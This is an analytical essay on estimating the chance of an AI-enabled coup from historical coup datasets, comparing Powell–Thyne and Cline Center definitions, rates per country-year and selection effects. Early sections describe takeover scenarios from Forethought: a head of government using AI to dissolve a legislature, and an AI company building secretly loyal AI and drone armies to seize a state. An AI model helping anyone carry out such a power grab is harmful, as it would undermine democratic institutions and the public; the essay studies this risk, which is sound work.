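# Using global coup data to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled coup

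## Why an estimate of AI-enabled coups might start from coup data

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of state power, usually by soldiers or by people who already hold high office. Political scientists have kept worldwide lists of coups for decades. Two of these lists, one by Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne and the other by the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, go back to the years after the Second World War. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. No such coup has happened yet, so an estimate of its probability has to start from records of other events, and past coups are the most similar events that anyone has counted worldwide.

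Some existing estimates start from judgement instead of coup data. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the risk for the United States at 10 percent and called the number "very made up". When asked for his reasons, he said it was fairly likely that very few companies would build superintelligent AI and that their leaders would want more power. He was less sure that a company leader would take an egregious step, such as building AI that is secretly loyal to him, or that the plan would then work. Two uncertain steps at 40 percent each give 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), which he treated as in the same rough range as 10 percent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a head of government could also stage a coup, which would add to the risk.

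*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forum writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance of a different event, that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future, at about 23 percent. That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

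A reader who doubts one of these inputs has no record to check it against. Davidson's figure also lacks a time span. Ten percent is about 1 percent a year if spread over ten years, but only about 0.35 percent a year over thirty.

### Counting in country-years

Suppose an observer counts 20 coups in 100 countries over 10 years. One country observed for one year is a country-year, so the observer has 100 × 10 = 1,000 country-years. These form the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. The base rate is how often the event occurred in the reference class, which here is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, or 2 coups per 100 country-years. Someone who knows nothing else about one of these countries can start with a 2 percent chance of a coup there next year. This starting probability, before weighing evidence specific to the case, is called a prior. News that the country's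 army has gone unpaid for months would be a reason to raise the estimate.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the division. A narrower class fits the case more closely but contains fewer events to count. Suppose that 20 of the 100 countries are rich and that only one of the 20 coups happened in a rich country. The rate is then 1 in 200 country-years, or 0.5 percent, among rich countries and 19 in 800, or about 2.4 percent, among the rest. The lower rate seems the better prior for a question about a rich country, but it rests on a single coup. Without that coup the count would be zero, and few people would accept zero as the chance of a coup next year.

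The real numbers are close to the invented ones. *Coups and regimes*, an online analysis based on the Powell–Thyne data, gives 491 coup attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about 4 per 100 country-years. Roughly half succeeded, so there were about 2 successful coups per 100 country-years.

Small yearly probabilities are easy to misread. Good Authority's *where are coups most likely to occur in 2017*, a set of forecasts for named countries, points out that ten countries with a 10 percent risk each should produce one coup attempt on average. If one of those countries went a year without an attempt, that would not show that the forecast was wrong. Showing that would take a long run of forecasts. The forecasters tested theirs by giving their models data only up to a certain date and comparing the results with the coups that followed. Nobody can yet run that test on a forecast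 of AI-enabled coups.

### What an AI-enabled coup is

An AI-enabled coup, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use the term, is one in which a person or small group depends on advanced AI systems to seize state power. Using a chatbot to edit a radio address would not make a coup AI-enabled. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and they wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. Such AI could do work that plotters have always needed other people to do, and those people may refuse.

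Two scenarios, both adapted from Forethought, are enough to work with.

In the ruler scenario, a head of government uses AI to remove the limits on his power. He moves all frontier AI development into a new state agency on grounds of national security and keeps the strongest systems for himself. They help his party win landslide elections, while he monitors the population and takes selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. He can then dissolve the legislature without meaningful resistance.

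In the company scenario, the leaders of an AI company use their systems to take over a state. The company automates its research, then replaces its employees and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, disables key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

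The ruler scenario has a historical counterpart in the self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes more power. Davidson calls this an executive coup. His clearest example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He told AXRP that it is hard to say when the old legal order ended. This makes such cases hard to count, because coup data record each country-year as either having a coup or not. Identifying a self-coup is harder still in a state that is already autocratic. Davidson thinks an AI-enabled executive coup is worryingly likely in China and Russia, but concedes that in China it might only cement the existing system.

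Parts of the ruler scenario have a basis in current politics. Dictators have long preferred loyal mediocrities to able officials who might turn on them. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that AI could let them avoid that trade-off. He cites the United Arab Emirates prime minister's announcement that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Gunitsky doubts that a ruler can do without people altogether, because the systems still need a small staff of engineers and data scientists.

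The company scenario looks less like the coups in coup datasets, where most plotters are soldiers. It also seems to require one company to pull well ahead of the others. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of each other in capabilities, though she thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, could make the situation far more precarious. In nonplus's estimate, routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 percent, out of a total of 23 percent. Their share is limited mainly because a company has to get past a government that can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the rest involves a head of government. The scenarios can also combine, and in one of the two largest routes a democratic head of government works with a leading AI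 company.

### The outside view and the missing reference class

The case for starting from frequencies goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who observed in the 1970s that people predict from the particulars of a case and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman later called reasoning from the particulars the inside view and reasoning from similar cases the outside view. His favourite example was a team, himself included, that set out to write a school curriculum and expected to need about two years. When Kahneman asked a member about comparable teams, he recalled that some 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. Their own team took eight. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics later run by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly a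 tenth. The training told forecasters to look for comparable past cases, but it also taught other habits, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the outside view alone. New technology need not weaken the argument. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), drawing on its authors' experience with environmental alarms, argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. It also warns against catastrophe figures that only seem precise, and that warning applies to priors from coup data too.

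The opposing worry is that a new technology has no valid reference class. Past coups happened at the rate they did because plotters needed soldiers. According to Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, as Davidson summarises it, a military coup succeeds when the plotters convince the rest of the armed forces that it has already won, since nobody wants to fight on the losing side. If machines that obey one person replace the soldiers, those expectations may no longer decide the outcome, and the old frequency would then describe a process that no longer operates. Forethought expects the danger to extend to stable democracies, where the historical rate is lowest. Someone who takes this view can argue that a count of past coups supports a prior of 0.1 percent no better than one of 10 percent, and that the division makes a guess look better supported than it is. A milder version of the worry applies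 even without AI, because hardly any other country is, like the United States, a rich presidential democracy more than two centuries old.

Forecasters who start from the outside view must also choose which version of it to use. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting platform, one user answered a question about successful coups worldwide over six months. The user left out the 1950s, when decolonisation in Africa was still under way, and counted 1.65 successful coups a year from 1960 to 2023. Under a Poisson distribution, a standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−1.65), or about 81 percent. The user then made the natural mistake of halving this probability to 40 percent for six months. The correct method is to halve the rate to 0.825, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.825), or about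 56 percent.

The starting year matters too. When another user of the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked for the same calculation from 2000 onwards, the rate fell to about 1.0 a year and the yearly probability to about 65 percent. A different forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative skipped the Poisson model and computed the share of past half-years in which the answer would have been yes:

| Counting from | Powell–Thyne | Cline Center |
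|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 53% | 66% |
| 1980 | 48% | 59% |
| 2000 | 39% | 49% |
| 2020 | 85% | 83% |

The 2020 row covers only a few years, and the forecaster was unsure whether the increase it shows was significant or would last. The forecaster settled on 48 percent. Although everyone in this exchange took the outside view, defensible choices of list and starting year still gave answers from 39 to 85 percent.

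### From a count to a yearly probability

Estimating the chance of an AI-enabled coup involves the same choices as estimating the chance of any coup, plus some of its own. The first choice is the dataset, because its coding rules determine whether the count includes rulers' self-coups or plots that the authorities broke up in advance. Dividing attempts and successful coups by country-years then gives the raw rates. These need correcting for period, since coups became rarer after the Cold War and more frequent after 2020, and for the country's wealth and type of government. The next step is to estimate how much AI would raise the number of attempts, the share that succeed, or both, and recompute the rate. The result still leaves out any features of the AI scenarios that coup datasets don't record, which may not be possible to express as a multiplier.

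The result should be a yearly probability for a named country, with a range. A worldwide figure is a poor guide to the risk in any one country, since the 81 percent above is the chance of at least one successful coup anywhere. The estimate should also include its assumptions about AI, including whether systems of the kind Forethought describes exist that year.

The range, which can be wide, comes from repeating the calculation with each reasonable choice. A hypothetical estimate might be 0.3 percent a year, with a range from 0.05 to 1 percent. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the chance of at least one such coup in ten years would be about 3 percent, with a range from 0.5 to nearly 10 percent.

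## What the Powell–Thyne and Cline Center datasets count as a coup

The two main coup datasets can give different answers to the same question, as they did for the RAND forecaster who counted half-years. Most of the difference probably comes from how they define a coup. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count only attempts by insiders to remove the leader in office. The Cline Center also counts seizures of extra power by sitting leaders, attempts by groups outside the state and, as a separate category, plots that the authorities broke up before they were carried out.

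### Powell and Thyne's definition

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares 14 earlier studies, which differ on who can carry out a coup and by what means. It counts an event as a coup attempt only if the event is illegal and overt, is carried out by soldiers or other members of the state elite, and aims to remove the chief executive in office. Each condition excludes some events that a newspaper might call a coup.

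To count as a coup in the Powell–Thyne dataset, an attempt must be illegal. During mass protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong advised the prime minister to step down. Powell and Thyne exclude this episode because the advice put pressure on the prime minister but broke no law. They set no minimum number of deaths, since most coups are bloodless.

An attempt also has to be overt, meaning that somebody visibly moves to take power. This excludes plots and rumours, which large news organisations often miss and which governments have a motive to invent or exaggerate as an excuse for repression. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. Nobody can know whether the officers would have acted, and the dataset excludes the case. It also excludes any attempt that prosecutors first alleged afterwards, at a trial.

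The perpetrators must come from inside the state. Half of the earlier studies counted only attempts by soldiers and other security forces, while some of the others included civilian groups or mercenaries. Powell and Thyne include civilian members of the government, because civilians often start a coup and the military decides later whether to back it. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia's attempt failed because he could not win enough support in the army. Counting only attempts by soldiers would leave out such failures and make coups look more successful than they are. Foreign powers may help with a coup but not lead it. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, even though it would probably not have happened without the CIA. The removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not count, because the Tanzanian army carried it out.

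Finally, the target must be the sitting chief executive. In December 1964, military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested politicians, but they left the president in place, so this does not count as a coup attempt. The same requirement excludes self-coups, because a leader cannot unseat himself. In Syria in 1962, Khaled el-Azm became premier through a vote of confidence, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Powell and Thyne count neither step as a coup, because the first was lawful and the leader himself carried out the second.

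An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Gorbachev for three days, so they failed. Powell and Thyne concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They considered an alternative from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, under which a coup succeeds if the conspirators install a government of their choosing. Applying it, however, requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. After the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, its leaders held elections and barred members of the military from standing. The seven-day rule is easier to check, though it delays the coding of new events. When Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their online data, they marked the entry as tentative and promised to code the outcome within a week.

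### From 2,141 candidates to 457 attempts

Powell and Thyne first pooled the 14 earlier sources, which gave them 2,141 candidate events for 1950 to 2006. Many entries lacked a month or day, so Powell and Thyne merged 882 entries with others that had fuller dates, which left 1,259 alleged coups. They accepted 377 of these because at least two sources agreed on the exact date and outcome, confirmed another 73 from historical accounts, and rejected the other 809. Finally, they searched news coverage up to 2010 and added seven events that none of the 14 sources had. This brought the total to 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

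| Reason for rejecting the event | Events |
|---|---|
| No evidence that it happened | 171 |
| No overt attempt, mostly plots and rumours | 167 |
| Rebel or insurgent fighting | 153 |
| Date too vague to identify the event | 89 |
| Seizure of power by the leader in office | 52 |
| Target was not the chief executive | 46 |
| Legal removal of the executive | 45 |
| Popular protest | 43 |
| Assassination attempt without a wider plot to take power | 25 |
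| Foreign government or mercenaries | 18 |
| Total | 809 |

The article's text gives 139 events with vague dates, but the rows add up to 809 only if that number is 89, which also matches the percentage in the article's table.

The sources that first listed the rejected events often used broader definitions, so most of these events were not mistakes. One source included a 1981 offensive by Salvadoran guerrillas, whose leaders urged soldiers to defect. Powell and Thyne reject it because no part of the government helped the rebels. They also found 38 events in a leading dataset of armed conflicts, compiled by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, that they thought were better described as coups. Anyone who adds a civil-war rate to a coup rate to get an overall risk of violent takeover would count those events twice.

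A user who disagrees with an exclusion can reverse it. Powell and Thyne's codebook describes a separate file that lists all the candidate events, gives the reason for each rejection, and has a column for self-coups. Adding the 52 self-coups back would raise the number of attempts by about 11 percent. However, those 52 are a poor count of all self-coups, because they include only the ones that appeared in the 14 sources, several of which covered only coups by soldiers. Powell and Thyne refer readers who want to study power grabs by executives to Polity IV, a dataset on types of political regime.

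### Reporting bias

Foreign newspapers are more likely to miss a coup attempt that fails within an hour in a remote barracks than a coup that replaces the head of government. Powell and Thyne rely heavily on Western news. The *New York Times* makes up 77 percent of the sources they list, partly because they preferred a source that other researchers could easily look up.

Powell and Thyne tested for bias using the 171 events that an earlier source had recorded but for which they found no evidence. If Western newspapers systematically missed coups in some regions or decades, these events should be concentrated there. Their share was highest in the regions that Western media cover least, but neither the differences between regions (χ² = 4.27, p about 0.37) nor the correlation with the year (r = −0.15, p about 0.25) was statistically significant.

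This is moderately reassuring, but the test cannot detect attempts that no scholar had heard of. If the missing events are mainly failures, the true attempt rate is higher than the recorded one and the success share is lower, while the number of successful coups hardly changes. For example, if 50 failed attempts between 1950 and 2010 went unrecorded, the total would be 507 instead of 457, and the success share would fall from about 50 percent to 45 percent (227 / 507). An estimate that uses only successful coups avoids most of this problem.

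### The Cline Center's broader definition

The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) defines a coup as an organised effort to remove a country's chief executive suddenly and irregularly, or to displace the top level of any branch of government. An event must meet five criteria: one or more people initiated it, the target has meaningful control over national policy, the threat to the target's hold on power is credible, the means are illegal or irregular, and the effort is organised, which excludes a purely spontaneous riot.

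Unlike Powell and Thyne, the Cline Center can count an event as a coup when the target is a legislature or supreme court, or when the perpetrators hold no position in the state. The Cline Center acknowledges that other researchers would classify many attacks by outsiders as insurgencies, and it leaves users to decide whether to keep these attacks in the data.

Each event has one of three outcomes. It is a conspiracy if the authorities stop the plan before anyone acts, an attempted coup if the plotters act and fail, and a successful (or "realized") coup if the plotters seize or remove the target's authority. Unlike the seven-day rule, this definition of success sets no minimum period.

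The current version of the Cline Center dataset, 2.2.2, dates from February 2026. The project's home page, *Coup d'État Project*, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 are realized coups, 408 are attempted coups and 281 are conspiracies. Excluding conspiracies leaves 880 events, compared with 491 attempts since 1950 in the Powell–Thyne data. The Cline data also include more successful coups, 472 against roughly 245. The Cline data start five years earlier, but that can explain only a small part of these differences. The rest must come mainly from what each project accepts as a coup.

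The Cline Center also labels each event by who initiated it. The labels include military coups, coups by rebels, dissident coups and auto-coups, its term for self-coups. A dissident coup comes from a small group of discontented people, who may be former officials, religious leaders, business owners or other civilians. In an auto-coup, the sitting chief executive uses illegal or extra-legal means to take extraordinary powers, take over other branches' powers, or make the legislature or courts powerless.

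In Ciciora's interview *Why was the Jan. 6 assault on the US Capitol considered an 'auto-coup d'état'?*, Scott Althaus, the center's director, described how common these types were among the 975 events then in the dataset. Nearly 30 percent were dissident coups, the most common type, and only 40 events were auto-coups. Over a third of events had two or more labels, including 114 that were both military and dissident coups, so adding up the totals for each type counts many events more than once.

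Althaus also reported that 75 percent of auto-coup attempts succeeded, compared with 56 percent of military coups and 16 percent of dissident coups. A dataset that excludes auto-coups therefore misses a rare type that usually succeeds. However, the 75 percent figure is based on about 40 cases and may be too high, because a leader who considers a power grab and backs down early may leave nothing to record.

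The entries for the United States show how broad the definition is. In early 2021, KTVZ reported that the dataset's only American event besides the attack on the Capitol was a 1948 conspiracy by Communist Party members to overthrow the government. The Cline Center was then reviewing whether to add the 1996 murder of an Arkansas family by white supremacists who wanted to found their own nation. Few people who ask about the risk of a coup in the United States have events like these in mind.

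### Three cases in democracies

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol while Congress was certifying his election defeat. Two days later, the Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) left open whether this was an attempted coup, because it was not yet clear whether anyone had organised the attack in advance, or whether the attackers wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt it. By 27 January the center had seen enough evidence on both points, and its *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021) classified the attack as an attempted dissident coup because organised groups had tried to take over Congress's authority to certify the election. In December 2022 the center also labelled it an auto-coup, citing evidence that Trump himself had been actively involved in trying to displace that authority.

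The January 6 attack fails Powell and Thyne's test. As Powell (2023) points out in *Why We Don't Call January 6 a Coup*, nobody was trying to remove the sitting executive, Donald Trump, and Joe Biden was only the presumed successor. Powell was answering the political scientist Paul Poast, who had argued that the attack had the usual features of a coup, including a regime insider and advance planning, and that scholars were giving the United States the benefit of the doubt. Powell replied that scholars had treated other countries the same way. Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and Yahya Jammeh in the Gambia in 2016 both tried to stay in office after losing elections, and neither case is generally called a coup. He added that the usual defences against coups strengthen the incumbent against challengers, so they are the wrong remedy when the incumbent is the danger.

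Powell's argument justifies excluding such events from a list of attempts to oust leaders, but an estimate of how often leaders try to keep power illegally should include the cases of Gbagbo, Jammeh and Trump. Including only the American case would inflate the American rate relative to other countries' rates. In a reference class as narrow as old, rich democracies, whether that case is included can also determine whether the count is zero.

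Brazil's 2022 election also led to a dispute over what counts as a coup. Supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, camped outside barracks and called on the army to intervene against the winner, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. On 8 January 2023, a week into Lula's term, thousands of them attacked the National Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. According to Powell and Ben Hammou, in *Brazil's 8 January insurrection*, this was closer to a coup attempt than the attack on the Capitol because it targeted a sitting president. But no soldiers, police or civilian officials openly took part. Powell and Ben Hammou call it coup advocacy, an effort to create enough chaos that the army would step in. The Cline definition does not require insiders, so such an attack could count as an attempted dissident coup if it was organised and the threat was credible.

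In version 2.1.3, released in February 2024, the Cline Center reclassified a different Brazilian event from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. The Cline Center's record of the dataset dates the event to December 2022 in the description and December 2023 in the version log. December 2022 is much more plausible because it falls between the election and Lula's inauguration. The change left the total number of events the same but removed one attempt from Brazil's count, so the number of attempts in large democracies differs between this version and the previous one.

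In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The National Assembly voted unanimously just after 1 a.m. to demand its repeal, and Yoon announced at about 4:30 a.m. that he would lift it, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, calls the episode a self-coup and notes that elite military units had orders to occupy key institutions. Powell and Thyne's rules exclude it, regardless of how many troops were involved, because the president was acting on his own behalf. It fits the Cline definition of an attempted auto-coup because Yoon used soldiers against the legislature.

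All three cases involve countries where successful military coups now seem unlikely, and a count based on Powell and Thyne's criteria would leave them all out. Their absence would partly result from how the criteria define a coup, so it is not evidence that these democracies faced no danger. The definition has also changed over time. Powell and Ben Hammou note that in the eighteenth century people used the word "coup" for the actions of princes, who already held power. Scholars began to focus on soldiers during the Cold War, when armies were removing many governments.

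### How much the lists change

The Cline Center has revised its data repeatedly since releasing version 2.0.0 in 2020. The totals below come from its project pages and statements.

| Version | Released | Covers 1945 to | Realized | Attempted | Conspiracies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | November 2020 | 2019 | 426 | 336 | 181 | 943 |
| 2.1.0 | December 2022 | 2022 | 441 | 346 | 188 | 975 |
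| 2.1.3 | February 2024 | 2023 | 443 | 352 | 205 | 1,000 |
| 2.2.2 | February 2026 | early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 1,161 |

The Cline Center's total has grown by 218 events, or 23 percent, in the little over five years since 2019, mostly because it rechecked events from other lists. Between the version with 1,000 events and the current one, it added 161 events. Of these, 66 came from events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from Colpus, another coup dataset, so at least 70 percent of the additions came from other lists. The remaining 48 came from the Cline Center's regular annual review. To measure a trend, one should use the dates of events within a single version rather than compare totals across versions.

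From version 2.0.0 to version 2.2.2 of the Cline Center dataset, the number of recorded realized coups increased by 11 percent, attempted coups by 21 percent and conspiracies by 55 percent. We would expect this if successful coups are easier to find than plots. An estimate based on successful coups is therefore less likely to change with the next version than one that includes attempts or conspiracies.

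Governments invent plots, and more searching has not removed this problem. Since version 2.0.0, the Cline Center (2020) has required at least two sources for every event, but two newspapers can report the same false announcement from an interior ministry. The 281 conspiracies are therefore the least reliable part of the data.

The Powell–Thyne data will also change soon. In a notice dated 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced larger updates within weeks that "will lead to substantial revisions", with earlier versions kept in an archive. Anyone who uses the data should save the file and give its date next to the estimate. Otherwise, a reader who later repeats the calculation and gets a different result will not know whether the cause is an error or a new edition.

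Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it seems. Powell and Thyne based theirs partly on earlier work by the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation that tracks political violence, and the Cline Center drew on both of these sources. A coup that appears in all three may therefore come from one original source.

### Two other datasets

The Center for Systemic Peace keeps its own coup list. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) counts a coup as successful only if the new executive exercises power for at least a month, so a junta that fell after two weeks would be a failed coup on this list but a successful one in Powell and Thyne's data. Marshall and Marshall list successful coups, failed attempts, discovered plots and alleged plots separately, and express full confidence only in the list of successes. Their yearly file marks self-coups but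 does not count them as coups. Powell notes that the center nevertheless lists 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup while omitting similar attempts by leaders abroad. The Colpus dataset, introduced in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021), adds information about the plotters' aims. It separates coups that replace the leader but keep the ruling group from coups that change the ruling group, which matters when correcting for wealth. Two of its creators are preparing a companion dataset on self-coups. In The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup?*, they report 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, including Yoon's. They exclude power grabs that follow constitutional procedure, such as Evo Morales's extension of term limits in Bolivia in 2017, which the courts approved.

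### Choosing a dataset

The Powell–Thyne data are the better choice for estimating the chance that soldiers or officials will overthrow the head of government. Their definition matches that question, the seven-day rule makes success easy to verify, and there are no plots to filter out. They are a poor choice for estimating the chance that the head of government will illegally take over the powers of the legislature or the courts, because their definition excludes such events. The Cline auto-coups, realized and attempted, are a better starting point for that question, and the companion to Colpus may become one for elected leaders.

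Neither of Forethought's two scenarios meets the Powell–Thyne definition, because in one the ruler is already in office and in the other the company's leaders are not part of the state. The closest Cline labels are auto-coup for the ruler and dissident coup, whose initiators can include business owners, for the company. Anyone selecting events by label should count each event once, since many have several labels, and should normally exclude conspiracies.

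Before calculating a rate, a researcher can often detect a mismatch between question and dataset by choosing two or three past events that the question clearly includes and looking them up in the dataset. Someone worried about executive takeovers might choose Yoon's martial law and Gbagbo's refusal to leave office. If the dataset omits both, a low rate calculated from it is little evidence that such takeovers are rare.

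A success share near 40 percent also suggests that someone has counted thwarted plots as attempts. In the current Cline data, 472 of the 1,161 events are realized coups, or 41 percent. Excluding conspiracies leaves 880 events and raises the share to 54 percent, close to the half that Powell and Thyne found. Multiplying the lower share by an attempt rate from the Powell–Thyne data, which exclude plots, would understate the rate of successful coups by about a fifth.

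## Computing attempt and success rates per country-year

The Powell–Thyne data give the simplest global rates. In *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis on coups and on leaders who overstay their terms, Zhu counts 491 attempts since 1950 in a little over 12,000 country-years. The plotters removed the leader in 245 of those attempts.

- Attempt rate: 491 / 12,000 = 4.1 percent per country-year
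- Success share: 245 / 491 = 49.9 percent
- Successful-coup rate: 245 / 12,000 = 2.0 percent per country-year

The successful-coup rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed (0.041 × 0.499 = 0.020), so it can rise because plotters try more often, succeed more often, or both.

Anyone can repeat the calculation with Powell and Thyne's current list of coups by country, which marks each success with a 2 and each failure with a 1. Counting all the entries gives the attempts, and counting the 2s gives the successes. The list omits countries and years without a coup attempt, so the country-years have to come from a separate list of independent states. Each state counts for every year of its independence, even if it never had a coup attempt. One new event barely changes the attempt rate. For example, adding the Niger attempt of August 2026 raises it by less than 0.01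 percentage points.

The list of states matters slightly more, because some researchers leave out very small countries. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses 10,764 country-years for 1950 to 2021, or about 150 states a year, while Zhu's total averages about 160. With 150 states a year, the Powell–Thyne successful-coup rate would be 2.2 percent instead of 2.0.

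Chance adds a similar amount of uncertainty. If coups were independent events, a count of 245 would have a standard deviation of about 16 (the square root of 245). That gives a 95 percent range of roughly 214 to 276 coups, or 1.8 to 2.3 percent per country-year. The real range is wider, because coups cluster in particular countries and periods.

### How far the definition moves the rate

The Cline data start in 1945 and include 2025, so the denominator is slightly larger. With about 70 independent states in the late 1940s, the years 1945 to 1949 add about 350 country-years, and 2025 adds nearly 200, bringing the total to about 12,500. The table below shows the Cline Center's current totals divided by this number, with and without conspiracies.

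Baker and colleagues also use Cline data, but they count coup-years, meaning country-years with at least one coup event. They find 839, of which 376 had a successful coup. They label another 198 conspiratorial, which probably refers to the Cline Center's thwarted plots.

| What is counted | Attempts | Successes | Country-years | Attempt rate | Successful-coup rate | Success share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
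| Powell–Thyne events | 491 | 245 | 12,000 | 4.1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| Cline events, without conspiracies | 880 | 472 | 12,500 | 7.0% | 3.8% | 54% |
| Cline events, with conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 12,500 | 9.3% | 3.8% | 41% |
| Cline coup-years, without conspiracies | 641 | 376 | 10,764 | 6.0% | 3.5% | 59% |
| Cline coup-years, with conspiracies | 839 | 376 | 10,764 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 45% |

Depending on the definition used, the attempt rate can more than double, from 4.1 to 9.3 percent, and the successful-coup rate can nearly double. Both differences are far larger than the uncertainty from chance or from which states are counted. Including conspiracies adds 2.3 percentage points to the attempt rate but does not change the successful-coup rate, because the conspiracies counted are plots that were thwarted.

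The coup-year rates are lower than the event rates because Baker and colleagues count several events in the same country and year as one, and because they used an early 2023 edition of the data, which had about 180 fewer events than the current one. Coup-years are the right count for estimating the chance that a country has at least one coup next year, and events for estimating how many coups to expect.

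The Powell–Thyne rates don't include self-coups, because Powell and Thyne exclude power grabs by sitting leaders. Zhu compiled a separate list of what he calls autocoups, in which a leader refuses to hand over power when his term ends. It has 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024, of which 87 (79 percent) succeeded. That is about 0.9 attempts and 0.7 successes per 100 country-years. The two lists should hardly overlap, so adding Zhu's successes to Powell and Thyne's raises the rate of successful coups from 2.0 to about 2.7 per 100 country-years.

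The rate of self-coups depends even more on the definition than the rate of ordinary coups does. The Cline Center had labelled only about 40 events as auto-coups by the end of 2022, and three quarters of them succeeded, which gives about 0.25 successes per 100 country-years. Zhu's rate is nearly three times as high, even though his definition, unlike the Cline Center's, excludes leaders who take over powers from other branches without extending their time in office. President Yoon's martial law in South Korea would therefore probably not qualify. For the ruler scenario, a range of 0.25 to 0.7 percent is a more relevant starting point than the 2.0 percent for coups against a sitting leader.

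### Why about half of attempts succeed

The share of coup attempts that succeed in the Powell–Thyne data has barely changed since the dataset first appeared. It was 49.7 percent in 2011 (227 of 457 attempts) and is 49.9 percent in Zhu's count. The data include only attempts that plotters chose to make, and people who expected to fail mostly did not try, so this share does not give the odds for any officer who might try to overthrow his government.

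Suppose that 1,000 groups want to seize power. One hundred of them have a 50 percent chance of success, and the other 900 have a 5 percent chance. If only the first 100 act, about 50 of the 100 recorded attempts will succeed. But the average chance of success across all 1,000 groups is 9.5 percent, because the other 900 would have succeeded about 45 times if they had tried.

In a simple model, plotters attempt a coup if P × b is greater than (1 − P) × k, where P is their chance of success, b is what they gain if the coup succeeds, and k is what they lose if it fails. P must therefore exceed k / (b + k). If the gain and the loss are equal, plotters need better than even odds. If failure means execution and they weigh it three times as heavily as the gain, they need a chance of success above 75 percent.

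By this rule, the success share should be above 50 percent for plotters who weigh gain and loss equally, since some of them will have much better odds than the minimum. The actual share is lower. Plotters may overestimate their chances, or value power so highly that they accept poor odds. Some also act because waiting is dangerous, which can make a risky coup the better option. Idi Amin, for example, overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971, when Obote was trying to remove him from his army command.

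Zhu takes rare attempts and frequent success as a sign that plotters select their opportunities carefully. This is plausible, but the two rates would look the same if every possible coup had even odds and very few people wanted to try one. That alternative is hard to believe for countries such as Norway or Canada, where troops would probably disobey a general who ordered them to arrest the prime minister.

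The share of attempts that succeeded also differs widely between countries. Haiti and Venezuela each had 13 attempts, but 9 succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela. If each Venezuelan attempt had a 50% chance of success, the probability of all 13 failing would be about 1 in 8,000.

Selection is a problem for estimates that change either the attempt rate or the success rate and hold the other fixed, but not for those that use the successful-coup rate as it stands. Suppose some development raises the 900 weaker groups' chance of success from 5 to 50 percent, so that they also attempt coups. Attempts rise from 100 to 1,000 and successes from 50 to 500, but the success rate stays at 50 percent. Someone who expected easier coups to raise the success rate would miss the whole increase.

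### Coups as a coordination problem

A coup usually needs people to join it, and most of them will join only if they expect others to. Baker and colleagues built a statistical model of this problem, starting from what economists call a global game, in which each player has slightly different private information and has to guess what the others will do.

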